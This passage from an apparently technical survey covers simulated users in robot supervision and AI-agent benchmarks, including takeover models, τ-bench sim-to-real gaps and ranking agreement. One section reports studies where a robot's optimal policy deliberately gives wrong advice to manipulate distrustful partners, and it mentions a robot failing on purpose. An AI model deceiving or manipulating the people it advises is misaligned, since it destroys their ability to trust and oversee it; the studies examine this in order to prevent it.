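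*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this assumption with real behaviour. Eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, each a single time step with its action and result. The researchers also trained a reference agent on each task, which gave every situation a value *V* that is higher when the robot is closer to finishing.

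The robot's actions were about equally good, relative to the best available action, whether or not people took over. But takeovers tended to follow a lack of recent progress, when *V* had levelled off or fallen, for every participant and every task. This may be partly due to the protocol, which describes participants as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to do that, the result partly reflects that they followed instructions.

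The resulting model is

P(takeover at step *t*) = α if *V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

The fitted values are *k* = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

The negative threshold makes the fitted rule stricter than the phrase "when progress stalls" suggests. If the robot stands still, *V* changes by zero, which is above −0.158, so the lower probability applies. The higher probability applies only when the robot has moved much further from finishing, for instance by dropping an object. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a fall in *V* from 0.60 to 0.44 means the robot has gone from about 50 steps away from finishing to about 80.

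The researchers tested three models on held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of real takeovers that the model predicted.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Single action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the true rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model is clearly the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers didn't happen. The single-action model also beats chance, so bad individual actions carry some information about takeovers.

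These results imply that people took over at 17.5% of the steps that the progress model flagged and about 4.6% of the rest, far below the fitted probabilities of 59.9% and 37.7%. The two sets of figures may count takeovers differently. If they don't, the progress model takes over much too often, whereas the random model takes over at the right average rate by design.

### Ranking six learning algorithms

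A simulated supervisor is most useful if it leads researchers to choose the same algorithms they would choose with real supervisors. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning algorithms on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total. They repeated the comparison with each simulated supervisor and ranked the algorithms by final success rate.

The six algorithms use corrections in different ways. HIL adds them to the robot's stored experience, while HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate them. A third penalises whatever the robot did just before a takeover, and a fourth combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Q-OIL, the paper's own method, gives the robot a bonus for corrected steps. The sixth is Q-OIL without imitation.

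Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With six algorithms, swapping two neighbours gives 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

With the progress model, all six algorithms ranked in the same order as with the real supervisors, a correlation of 1.0. The other two models had lower correlations, and the random supervisor misordered the algorithms even though it matched the average. HIL did better with the random supervisor and worse with the single-action one. The single-action supervisor favoured HG-DAgger, probably because a supervisor who reacts to each bad action gives a correction exactly where the robot went wrong, which suits a method that copies corrections.

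Six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the human ranking is uncertain, since it rests on eight runs per algorithm. HIL and the penalty method failed to learn in the time available, so their order could easily change in a repeat. If they are neighbours in the ranking, swapping them would lower the correlation to 0.94. The reported changes are also among the older methods, so they don't show that a developer with the wrong supervisor would have chosen a different winner.

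The ranking test used new runs and varied the robot's starting position, which was fixed in the pilot. The two studies still overlap in their tasks, and HIL, which everyone supervised in the pilot, is one of the six algorithms. The paper doesn't say whether any of the four supervisors also took part in the pilot.

The overlap is less clear for the precision and recall figures. The researchers chose *k* and δ by trying many combinations on data they call held-out, and they also call the data behind those figures held-out. If the data are the same, the figures overstate the progress model's performance. The effect is probably small, because tuning two settings can't overfit thousands of steps by much, but the researchers describe a search like this only for their own model.

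The simulated supervisors also need a rule for what to do after taking over. Many methods assume that people's corrections are close to optimal. In the pilot, the average human correction left 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have, and 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from success. All three simulated supervisors therefore used a partly trained agent that succeeds 50–70% of the time. HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when corrections were perfect, but it fell behind as they got worse.

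### Ignoring advice or doing the opposite

People who distrust a robot may ignore its advice or do the opposite. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated both responses. Their robot scouts 15 sites and advises its partner at each one whether to wear heavy protective gear. Trust, *t*, runs from 0 to 1. It rises when the advice is right and falls when it is wrong, and wrong advice counts twice as much.

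In both models, the partner follows the robot's advice with probability *t*. Otherwise, the partner uses their own judgement in the ignoring model and does the opposite of what the robot advises in the opposing model. Suppose the robot knows the right choice, and the partner's own judgement is right with probability *q*. The partner then chooses correctly with the following probabilities.

| Partner | Honest advice | Opposite advice |
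|---|---|---|
| Ignores when distrustful | *t* + (1 − *t*) × *q* | (1 − *t*) × *q* |
| Opposes when distrustful | *t* | 1 − *t* |

Honest advice is better with the ignoring partner at any trust above zero, but deception is better with the opposing partner whenever trust is below 0.5. At a trust of one third, deceiving the opposing partner raises the chance of a correct choice from 33% to 67%. Deception also lowers trust, which makes further deception more effective. In one simulated setting, a single wrong recommendation lowers trust from 0.33 to 0.29, so the next piece of opposite advice works 71% of the time.

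A partner who reliably does the opposite of what the robot advises is as useful to it as one who reliably obeys. The optimal policy therefore manipulates the partner by giving bad advice when trust is low, and it acts to lower trust even when trust is slightly above the midpoint. This deception follows from the user model and a reward that counts only time and injuries, not from explicit programming.

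Guo and colleagues then let the robot plan with one model while the partner followed the other. The table shows average scores for an accurate robot and a starting trust of one third. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot assumes that the partner | Partner actually ignores | Partner actually opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores | −711 | −878 |
| Opposes | −809 | −768 |

Assuming the wrong form loses 98 points if the partner ignores bad robots and 110 if the partner opposes them. On these scores alone, assuming opposition is the better choice if the chance that the partner opposes is above about 47%. When trust starts at two thirds, assuming the wrong form loses at most 16 points, because both partners mostly follow the advice. The designer would therefore learn little from records of trusting users about which form is right, and would find out only after trust had fallen.

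In *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023), a robot learned the same strategy in a simulated card game. It advises its partner whether to accuse an opponent of cheating, and its reward depends only on how well the team does. With distrustful partners, the team reached the right decision 73% of the time, compared with 53% when the advice was random. But the simulation assumes that distrustful partners tend to go against the advice. Neither study had human participants, so their results show what follows from this assumption, which may not hold for people.

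Designers can discourage this manipulation through the reward or the user model. Guo and colleagues added a reward for gaining trust. In the setting above, with a robot that assumes opposition, this lowered the score from −768 to −833 if the partner really opposed, but raised it from −809 to −763 if the partner ignored advice. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) instead uses a version of the ignoring model, which removes the incentive to manipulate as long as the robot and the person have the same values. (Other user models can still reward deception, as with the table-clearing robot that failed on purpose.)

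### Which account fits people

A model that predicts trust accurately may still be wrong about how distrustful people act. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with advice from a drone. The drone planned with the opposing model, which assumes that people who distrust advice do the opposite. The trust model predicted participants' ratings with a typical error of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, there were only two options at each house, so anyone who rejected the advice did the opposite, whatever their reason. Bhat and colleagues recommend considering other models of behaviour.

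A better experiment records each person's choice before and after the advice. For numerical answers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) uses a measure that gives a person 1 for adopting the advice, 0 for ignoring it, and a negative score for moving away from it. With only two options, ignoring the robot and opposing it can be told apart only when the person's first choice already matches the advice. Someone who ignores the robot then keeps that choice, while someone who opposes it switches.

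*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) found, in an experiment on pension investments, that most participants moved in the direction the AI recommended but still gave considerable weight to their first judgement. This looks more like partly ignoring the advice than opposing it. The result is only weak evidence about distrustful people, because the participants were not selected for distrust.

### Checks before trusting a fitted model

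The first check is how well the model predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it. The score has to suit rare events. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an AI agent. Always predicting that the user won't intervene is right at 85.3% of the test steps but finds no interventions. Their best trained model is equally accurate and finds some of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.302, a modest improvement on the 0.257 for always predicting an intervention.

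The designer's choice of held-out data also matters. Huq and colleagues held out whole tasks, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. This tests predictions about new tasks, but testing predictions about new users requires holding out all the data from some people.

Next, the designer should compare the model with people separately in each condition, especially in conditions that a new policy would make more or less common. In the opening example, checking early and late questions separately reveals the error, which doesn't show in the average.

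The same comparison should be made for different kinds of people. Huq and colleagues found four styles of working with the agent, and one group never intervened. In the other groups, some people interrupted an agent stuck in a loop, which fits the progress model, but people also corrected single wrong actions. Others stepped in because they realised they had a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only when they saw the agent going against it. A rule fitted to robot arms would probably miss many of these interventions.

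The designer should then fit at least one alternative form to the same data, with the same amount of tuning, and compare their predictions on the same held-out people. A simple alternative is particularly useful because if a constant rate predicts almost as well as an elaborate model, the extra variables may be fitting noise.

Finally, the designer should solve for the best policy under each form that remains plausible. If the policies are the same, the designer doesn't need to find out which form is right. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) describe a case like this from simulated driving in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. The robot car had to get a driver ahead to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan, so they had to design a different task to make the user model matter.

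In that second task, the robot had to merge in front of another car. When the simulated driver was aggressive, one model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down, so the robot merged. This earned more reward than planning with a rival model, because the robot planned only a few steps ahead and the wrong prediction compensated for that. The form that predicts best may therefore not give the best policy, so the designer still has to compare the policies themselves.

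### The cost of richer models

A model flexible enough to represent any behaviour avoids these choices, but it can need much more data. Swamy and colleagues compared such a model, a neural network that predicts the driver's movements, with a structured one based on the assumption that drivers weigh up a few goals, such as avoiding collisions and making progress. When the structured model's assumptions were correct, the network needed about ten times as much data to perform as well.

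The network also needed data showing how drivers react to the robot car. In the recordings, the robot drove at a constant speed, so other drivers barely had to react to it. The network never learned that a driver would make room, and the robot waited for the other car to pass. Collecting new data with this cautious robot didn't help, because it never tried to merge. The network caught up with the structured model only when the researchers trained it on examples from the best policy, which a designer wouldn't normally have. The structured model could predict that drivers would make room because it assumed that they want to avoid collisions.

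Adding variables to a simple model has a similar drawback. Estimating a leaving rate of 18% to within 3 percentage points takes about 630 people. If the model has a separate rate for each of ten situations, estimating them all with roughly the same precision takes about 6,300. With only the original 630, each estimate is based on about 63 people and is accurate only to within roughly 9 points. A solver will then tend to favour situations whose estimated leaving rates are low by chance.

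Huq and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a separate model for each style of user. Each model generally predicted its own group best. The exception was the group that rarely intervened but usually kept control afterwards, which had only 11 intervention steps in the data. A model trained on a different group, with 37 intervention steps, predicted these users better than their own model did.

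## Measuring how language-model users differ from people

The fitted models of drivers and robot supervisors contain numbers that a designer can look up and correct. A language model prompted to play a customer has no such number for patience or cooperation, but its behaviour has the same effect as setting one. If it stays to the end of all 1,000 conversations, an agent trained with it learns the same thing as if the leaving rate had been set to zero. Researchers estimate these implicit values by putting the model and real people in the same situations and counting what each does.

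Most of these comparisons use the customer-service tasks that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) published in *τ-bench*, such as returning an air purifier or changing a flight. The reward is 1 if the final database is correct and 0 otherwise. A language model normally plays the customer, so researchers can replace it with a person and keep everything else the same.

### 451 people in the simulator's place

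For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people played the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers with the same agent. The paper compares how the people and the models communicate, release information, handle clarification and react to errors. Some of the larger differences follow.

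| Measure | People | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

Each measure gets a similarity score from 0 to 100, where *M* is the model's value and *H* is the human one:

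similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. Averaging such scores gives one number for each kind of behaviour. The measures are crude because they rely on word lists and text patterns. For example, "instead" counts as a reaction to an error even if the agent hasn't made one.

A separate measure, the calibration error, compares outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

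calibration error = sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate with the simulator − success rate with people|

Grouping the tasks matters because errors can cancel in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones with people, but on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones with a simulator. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the average success rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.10 because the simulator is off by 10 percentage points in each group.

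The composite index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four are the behaviour scores, one is 100 × (1 − calibration error), and the last measures how closely the model's ratings of the conversation match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with other people. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 (59.2) did worse than GPT-4o mini (72.1).

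The index is a poor guide for anyone who mainly wants to know how often an agent will succeed, because it falls by only one point for each 0.06 increase in calibration error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between different groups of people, but an index of only 60.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a calibration error of 0.339 and an index of 62.1. A designer who chose between them by the index would pick GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it gets success rates badly wrong.

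### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. The study attributes this to the simulated customers volunteering information, staying polite and going along with the agent's mistakes. In the air purifier task, a person who typed little more than a name and a postcode needed eight turns, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three.

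Early disclosure can raise the agent's success rate because the agent can make a mistake each time it has to ask for a detail. If it needs three details and handles each request correctly 95% of the time, it gets all three right only 86% of the time. A customer who states everything at the start makes those requests unnecessary. Cooperation can also help. When the agent opened the wrong booking, a person just repeated that it was wrong, whereas GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and suggested a booking to start with.

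However, evidence suggests that disclosure explains little of the gap. In UserProxyBench, Jain and Sandhu found that disclosing details too early was the most common way for simulated customers to break their instructions, but it lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 percentage points on average, and the median change was an increase of 3.3 points. Similarly, UserLM-8B gave nearly twice as many identifying details per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it. Going along with mistakes may matter more, but no one has tested it separately.

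Early disclosure changes what the agent has to do. Among successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. The reward was the same, so an agent trained with such customers can earn full reward without learning to gather information. A customer who never leaves has the opposite effect on training, because questions then seem to carry no risk. Knowing that a simulator is "too cooperative" therefore doesn't tell a designer whether the trained agent will ask too much or too little.

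Jain and Sandhu found at least one broken instruction in 24.4% of the successful conversations. On telecom tasks, the agent received the same reward of 0.947 with two simulated customers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini, but they followed all their instructions in 47.4% and 73.7% of conversations, respectively. The agent's reward alone would not have revealed this difference. A simulated customer that follows every instruction isn't necessarily realistic, since real people given the same instructions also make mistakes.

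### The reward and people's own judgments

The 451 participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged it successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a benchmark reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a 1. So they were about as likely to call a conversation successful when its reward was 0 as when it was 1.

Part of the disagreement comes from requests that company policy forbids. A correct refusal earns a reward of 1, though the customer doesn't get what they wanted. The agent may also solve a problem in an acceptable way that the answer key doesn't include, and some answer keys are wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks after removing those with faulty grading or instructions. People make mistakes too, for instance when the agent says it has made a change but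 records it incorrectly.

This limits what calibration can achieve, because even a simulator that reproduced human success rates perfectly would lead the designer to optimise a score that largely doesn't match people's own judgements. Asking the simulated customer for a rating doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, and its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale.

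### Hard tasks, moderate tasks and who the users are

*Lost in Simulation* compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's success rate varied by nearly nine points when only the simulated customer was changed.

To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. The calibration error with participants in the United States was 0.151. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer never did, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had a 60% success rate. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overestimated it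 on moderate ones.

The larger study found mostly overestimation, and later figures in *MIMESIS* suggest that this holds at every level of difficulty. With three frontier models as the customer, the success rate was 82.4% to 84.4%, or 18.8 to 20.8 points above the 63.6% for people. The calibration errors of these models run from 0.188 to 0.208. An error can equal the overall gap only if the simulator is never harder than people in any of the difficulty groups. (There is a complication, because *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5 as the agent, while the people had talked to GPT-5.2. A better agent could account for some of the gap.)

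The two human studies disagree less than it seems. The 18 tasks in *Lost in Simulation* have an average simulated success rate of 50.0%, compared with 45.2% for people in the United States, so the simulation was too easy overall there as well. The hardest group is the exception, probably in large part because of how the researchers chose the tasks. A simulated success rate of 0% can only be too low. If the simulated customer would complete a task 30% of the time in the long run, there is still a 0.7⁵ = 17% chance that it fails five times in a row and the task counts as impossible. New simulated runs on these tasks would probably also do better than 0%. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* avoided most of this problem by judging a task's difficulty from its average success rate across all the simulators.

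The uniformity of simulated customers may also contribute. One model playing the same customer five times tends to make the same mistake each time, whereas different people try different things and some succeed. This would push simulated success rates towards 0% and 100%. Neither explanation accounts as easily for the overestimate on moderate tasks, which seems to be a real effect of simulated customers being easier to serve.

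The causes of failure also differed. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user and 24.5% to the agent. For simulated customers, they attributed 40.0% to the user and 48.9% to the agent. A developer who relied on the simulation would work on the agent's execution errors and miss the misunderstandings that cause most failures with people.

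A single simulated success rate also can't match every group of users. Within the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The calibration errors were 0.117 and 0.203, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap widened to 19 points, though only 22 AAVE speakers were in that age group. The dialect gap remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. But all the Standard American English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Success rates among young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, with no significant differences by country.

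### Customers who are free to leave

Both studies paid people to pursue an assigned goal. A participant with instructions to return an air purifier doesn't lose interest in returning it, so these experiments can't measure the leaving rate that the ask-or-act example depends on.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, compared simulated customers with real ones using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a language model read everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and the simulated message on a five-point scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

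The simulated messages were too keen by an average of 0.09 steps for people who eventually paid and 0.40 steps for people who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages and simulated ones in 13.5%. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. An agent trained on the simulated customers would therefore learn to pitch too much.

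Chen also added to the simulator's prompt that it could be uninterested or impatient. This reduced the average error by a factor of five, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because simulated buyers were now too reluctant. Chen takes this as evidence that prompting can't fix the problem. I think that conclusion is too strong, because the simulator has no information about who will buy.

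Suppose that after identical conversations, half of the customers say "not now" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and buy. A perfect simulator would say "not now" half of the time, so it would look too keen compared with the non-buyers and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The simulator given the new instruction still showed this pattern, so it may be close to right for a designer who needs the average leaving rate. The plain simulator was too keen compared with both groups, so it does overstate customers' interest.

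### Pushing back

A simulator can also get the average right and still not respond to what the agent does. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, continuing the same conversations, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Huang's measure is the difference between these two effects:

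stance gap = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points

This kind of error can change which policy earns the higher reward. Suppose a designer penalises pushback and compares an assistant that corrects users with one that agrees with them. Agreeing reduces pushback by about 12 points with people but does not reduce it with Luna. If the simulator instead pushed back 10 points too often against both assistants, the comparison would be unaffected.

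Luna responded mainly to whether the assistant was right. After the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna pushed back 16.2% of the time when a judging model considered the claim correct and 58.1% when it did not. Real users pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time in the same two cases. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes, and Luna, playing that user, refuted its own argument.

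The size of the gap depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misread the request, and about half of these messages looked like disguised insistence. Counting half of them as pushback shrinks the gap to about −5 points, and counting all of them removes it. Other models also behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to challenges and endorsements much as people do, except that it pushed back about twice as often in both cases.

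Showing Luna real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to the human rate but did not make it more sensitive to challenges. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, did restore that sensitivity. But that prompt describes the effect Huang was measuring, so Luna may simply have followed the instruction.

### Sounding human and reproducing outcomes

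Prompts that ask for more human behaviour can make outcomes less realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports a test on 50 tasks in which GPT-5 mini was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the calibration error grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

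*MIMESIS* is a user simulator trained on human conversations and on users' own reports of what they were thinking, then rewarded for 13 realistic behaviours, such as changing requirements partway through or giving incomplete answers. Its calibration error on τ-bench is 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.081 between groups of people. This is a large improvement, though the uncertainty about which agent the simulated customers faced applies here too. *MIMESIS* scores lower than GPT-5.5 on communication style, at 51.8 against 55.2. Another trained simulator, Osim-8B, has a slightly higher composite index than *MIMESIS* but about twice its calibration error.

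Simulated users can match people more closely in style than in outcomes, or the reverse, because some habits affect the agent's chance of success much more than others. Dashes and thank-yous affect how human a conversation looks, but probably have almost no effect on whether the agent finds the right order. Giving up on the goal is rare and hard to notice in a sample of messages, but it cut the agent's success rate by about 51 points in UserProxyBench.

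*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) measured both targets for several ways of adding a persona to a language model. Its method, calibrated user embeddings (CUE), turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's habits, then converts those numbers into written instructions for any language model and adds example messages from similar users. PPol searches for persona-writing programs that produce realistic behaviour, and RealUserSim extracts personas from real conversations. In the table, detectability is how easily a judge can tell the simulated conversations from human ones, and the success error is the distance from the human success rate of 61%. Lower is better for both.

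| Persona method | GPT-5.4 Mini: detectability | GPT-5.4 Mini: success error | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: detectability | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite: success error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| PPol | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| RealUserSim | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| CUE | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With GPT-5.4 Mini, PPol was the hardest to tell from people but had the largest error in matching human success. The model without a persona was the easiest to detect, but it matched human success as well as CUE did. With Gemini, CUE was clearly better on both measures. With Llama 3.1 8B, CUE had a larger success error than the model without a persona (0.35 against 0.21).

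The causes of failure suggest why personas can backfire. With Gemini, the share of failures caused by the user differed from the human share by 67 percentage points under PPol and 62 under RealUserSim, but by only 12 without a persona and 6 under CUE. The simulated customers probably acted out their personalities so much that they neglected the task.

A simulator can also match the human success rate while behaving unlike people, because two errors can cancel. For example, it might disclose details too early, which helps the agent, and sometimes forget its goal, which hurts the agent. If the agent then got better at drawing details out of terse customers, its success rate would rise with people but not with the simulator. Kantharuban and Mueller therefore compare causes of failure as well as success rates. They tested only one agent on these tasks, so their results don't show whether better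 calibration would rank several agents correctly.

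## Checking whether simulated users and people pick the same winner

A designer who only wants to pick the best of several agents doesn't need accurate success rates. Simulated customers make agents on τ-bench look more successful than they are with people, but if every agent's success rate is inflated by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. Two agents swap places only if their errors differ by more than the real gap between their success rates.

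The test is to run the same agents on the same tasks with both kinds of user and compare the two rankings.

### A high correlation with the wrong winner

The following success rates are invented.

| Agent | With people | With simulated users | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| B | 68% | 84% | 16 |
| C | 55% | 70% | 15 |
| D | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| E | 25% | 42% | 17 |

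The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99, yet the simulator picks B when A does better with people.

Rank correlations look only at the order. Spearman's, which Teegavarapu and colleagues used for their six robot-learning algorithms, is 0.90 here. Another common choice, Kendall's τ, counts pairs of agents:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

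Nine of the ten pairs agree, so τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.80. Both rank correlations would have the same values if the simulator had swapped D and E instead, which wouldn't matter to someone choosing the best agent. Neither depends on the size of the gaps between success rates, either. If A succeeded with 85% of people, both correlations would stay the same, but choosing B would lose 17 percentage points instead of 2. The designer should report this loss as well as the correlation.

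A's lead with people may be due to chance. With 500 conversations per agent, the 95% interval for the 2-point lead runs from about −4 to +8, so the designer can't conclude that the simulator picked the wrong agent. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side takes about 4,100 conversations per agent. The designer can show the uncertainty by redrawing the people and tasks at random many times, recomputing both rankings each time, and counting how often the two winners match.

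Redrawing doesn't help with the small number of agents. Even if the simulator ordered five agents at random, τ would be 0.80 or higher about 4% of the time.

The last column of the table can be used to judge which simulated leads to believe. Simulation inflates agents' scores by 14.6 points on average, and the amount of inflation has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points across agents. The error in a gap between two agents is therefore typically about 2.7 × √2 = 3.8 points. B's simulated lead of 4 points over A is barely larger than that, whereas its lead of 14 over C is nearly four times as large. This error estimate is rough because it comes from only five agents, and it may not apply to an agent very different from them.

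### The right order from poor individual judgments

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on personalised chatbots in *PRISM-X*. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The first was the ordinary model, and the second had information about the person in its prompt. The third was trained on everyone's earlier ratings, and the fourth also learned a separate representation of each person from those ratings.

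GPT-4o then played a twin of each person, using their demographic details, values and stated preferences. In one condition, the twin read the person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

The researchers turned the rankings into an overall strength for each model, which correlated with the human strengths at 0.99 for twins that read and 0.98 for twins that talked. The twins that talked put all four models in the same order as people did, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The twins that read swapped the top two, despite their higher correlation.

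People would lose very little from that swap. They didn't clearly prefer either model in their final rankings (p = 0.31), and their ratings of the two differed by only about 1.5 points out of 100.

The twins were much worse at predicting their own person's preferences. The table compares their accuracy with how well people's ratings matched their own rankings.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Pairs in the same order |
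|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Twin that read | 40.1% | 61% |
| Twin that talked | 32.3% | 55.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% |

(The last column converts the reported values of Kendall's τ into shares of pairs.)

Such weak judgments can give the right order when many of them are averaged. Suppose simulated users prefer the better of two models only 55% of the time. Over 1,855 comparisons, the number of matched rankings in this study, that share has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the better model almost certainly wins overall.

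Averaging can't remove an error that always favours the same model. The twins that talked ranked the model listed first best 44.9% of the time, and the one listed last best 7.2% of the time. People had a much weaker preference, and it was for the last position. Kirk and colleagues randomised the positions, so this bias affected all four models alike, but a model that had always come first would probably have won.

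The twins also rewarded much of what people reward, including longer, more specific and more flattering answers. The two models trained on ratings gave longer answers, which helps explain why both twins and people preferred them, even though the twins talked about different subjects and flattered the models far more than people did. People also favoured models that acted like a friend, but the twins that talked didn't, so those twins could pick a different winner from people when comparing a chatty model with a businesslike one.

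The study supports using simulated users like these to choose one model for everyone, but gives little support for using them to choose a different model for each person.

### Simulators that agree with each other

When researchers have no results from people, they often check whether several simulators agree. Nathani and colleagues tested assistants that offer help unasked on 50 scenarios, using three language models as simulated users. Which assistant completed the most tasks depended on the simulated user, although they report that the relative order of the assistants stayed the same. Part of the order did stay the same, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet always had the largest share of its proposals accepted and Qwen 3 4B always completed the fewest tasks.

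| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.5% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 25.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.0% | 13.5% | 11.5% |

Claude beats Gemini by 10.5 points with the first simulated user and loses by 8 points with the third. Both gaps are about three times their standard error, so the reversal is probably real, at least for these scenarios. With Claude as a stricter simulated user, the top three are within a point of each other. Nobody repeated the comparison with people, so it is unclear which simulated user gives the right winner.

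Even perfect agreement between simulators would be weak evidence that people would pick the same winner, because simulators can share the same mistakes. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two simulators, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with each other and with people. It tested 15 language models in emotionally difficult conversations, such as refusing a refund to an angry customer. The simulated user updates its own levels of negative emotion and trust after each reply, and the final levels determine the score. For the human ranking, 42 annotators played the same users, talked to two models side by side and chose the better one, making 4,416 comparisons in total.

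The two simulated rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with each other, but lower correlations with the human ranking: 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both simulators ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. People ranked it fourth and preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the simulators had ranked fourth and fifth. Judging by the human ratings, people would choose Gemini over Claude about 60% of the time. Because the simulators agreed on the winner, checking one against the other would have made a designer more confident in the wrong choice.

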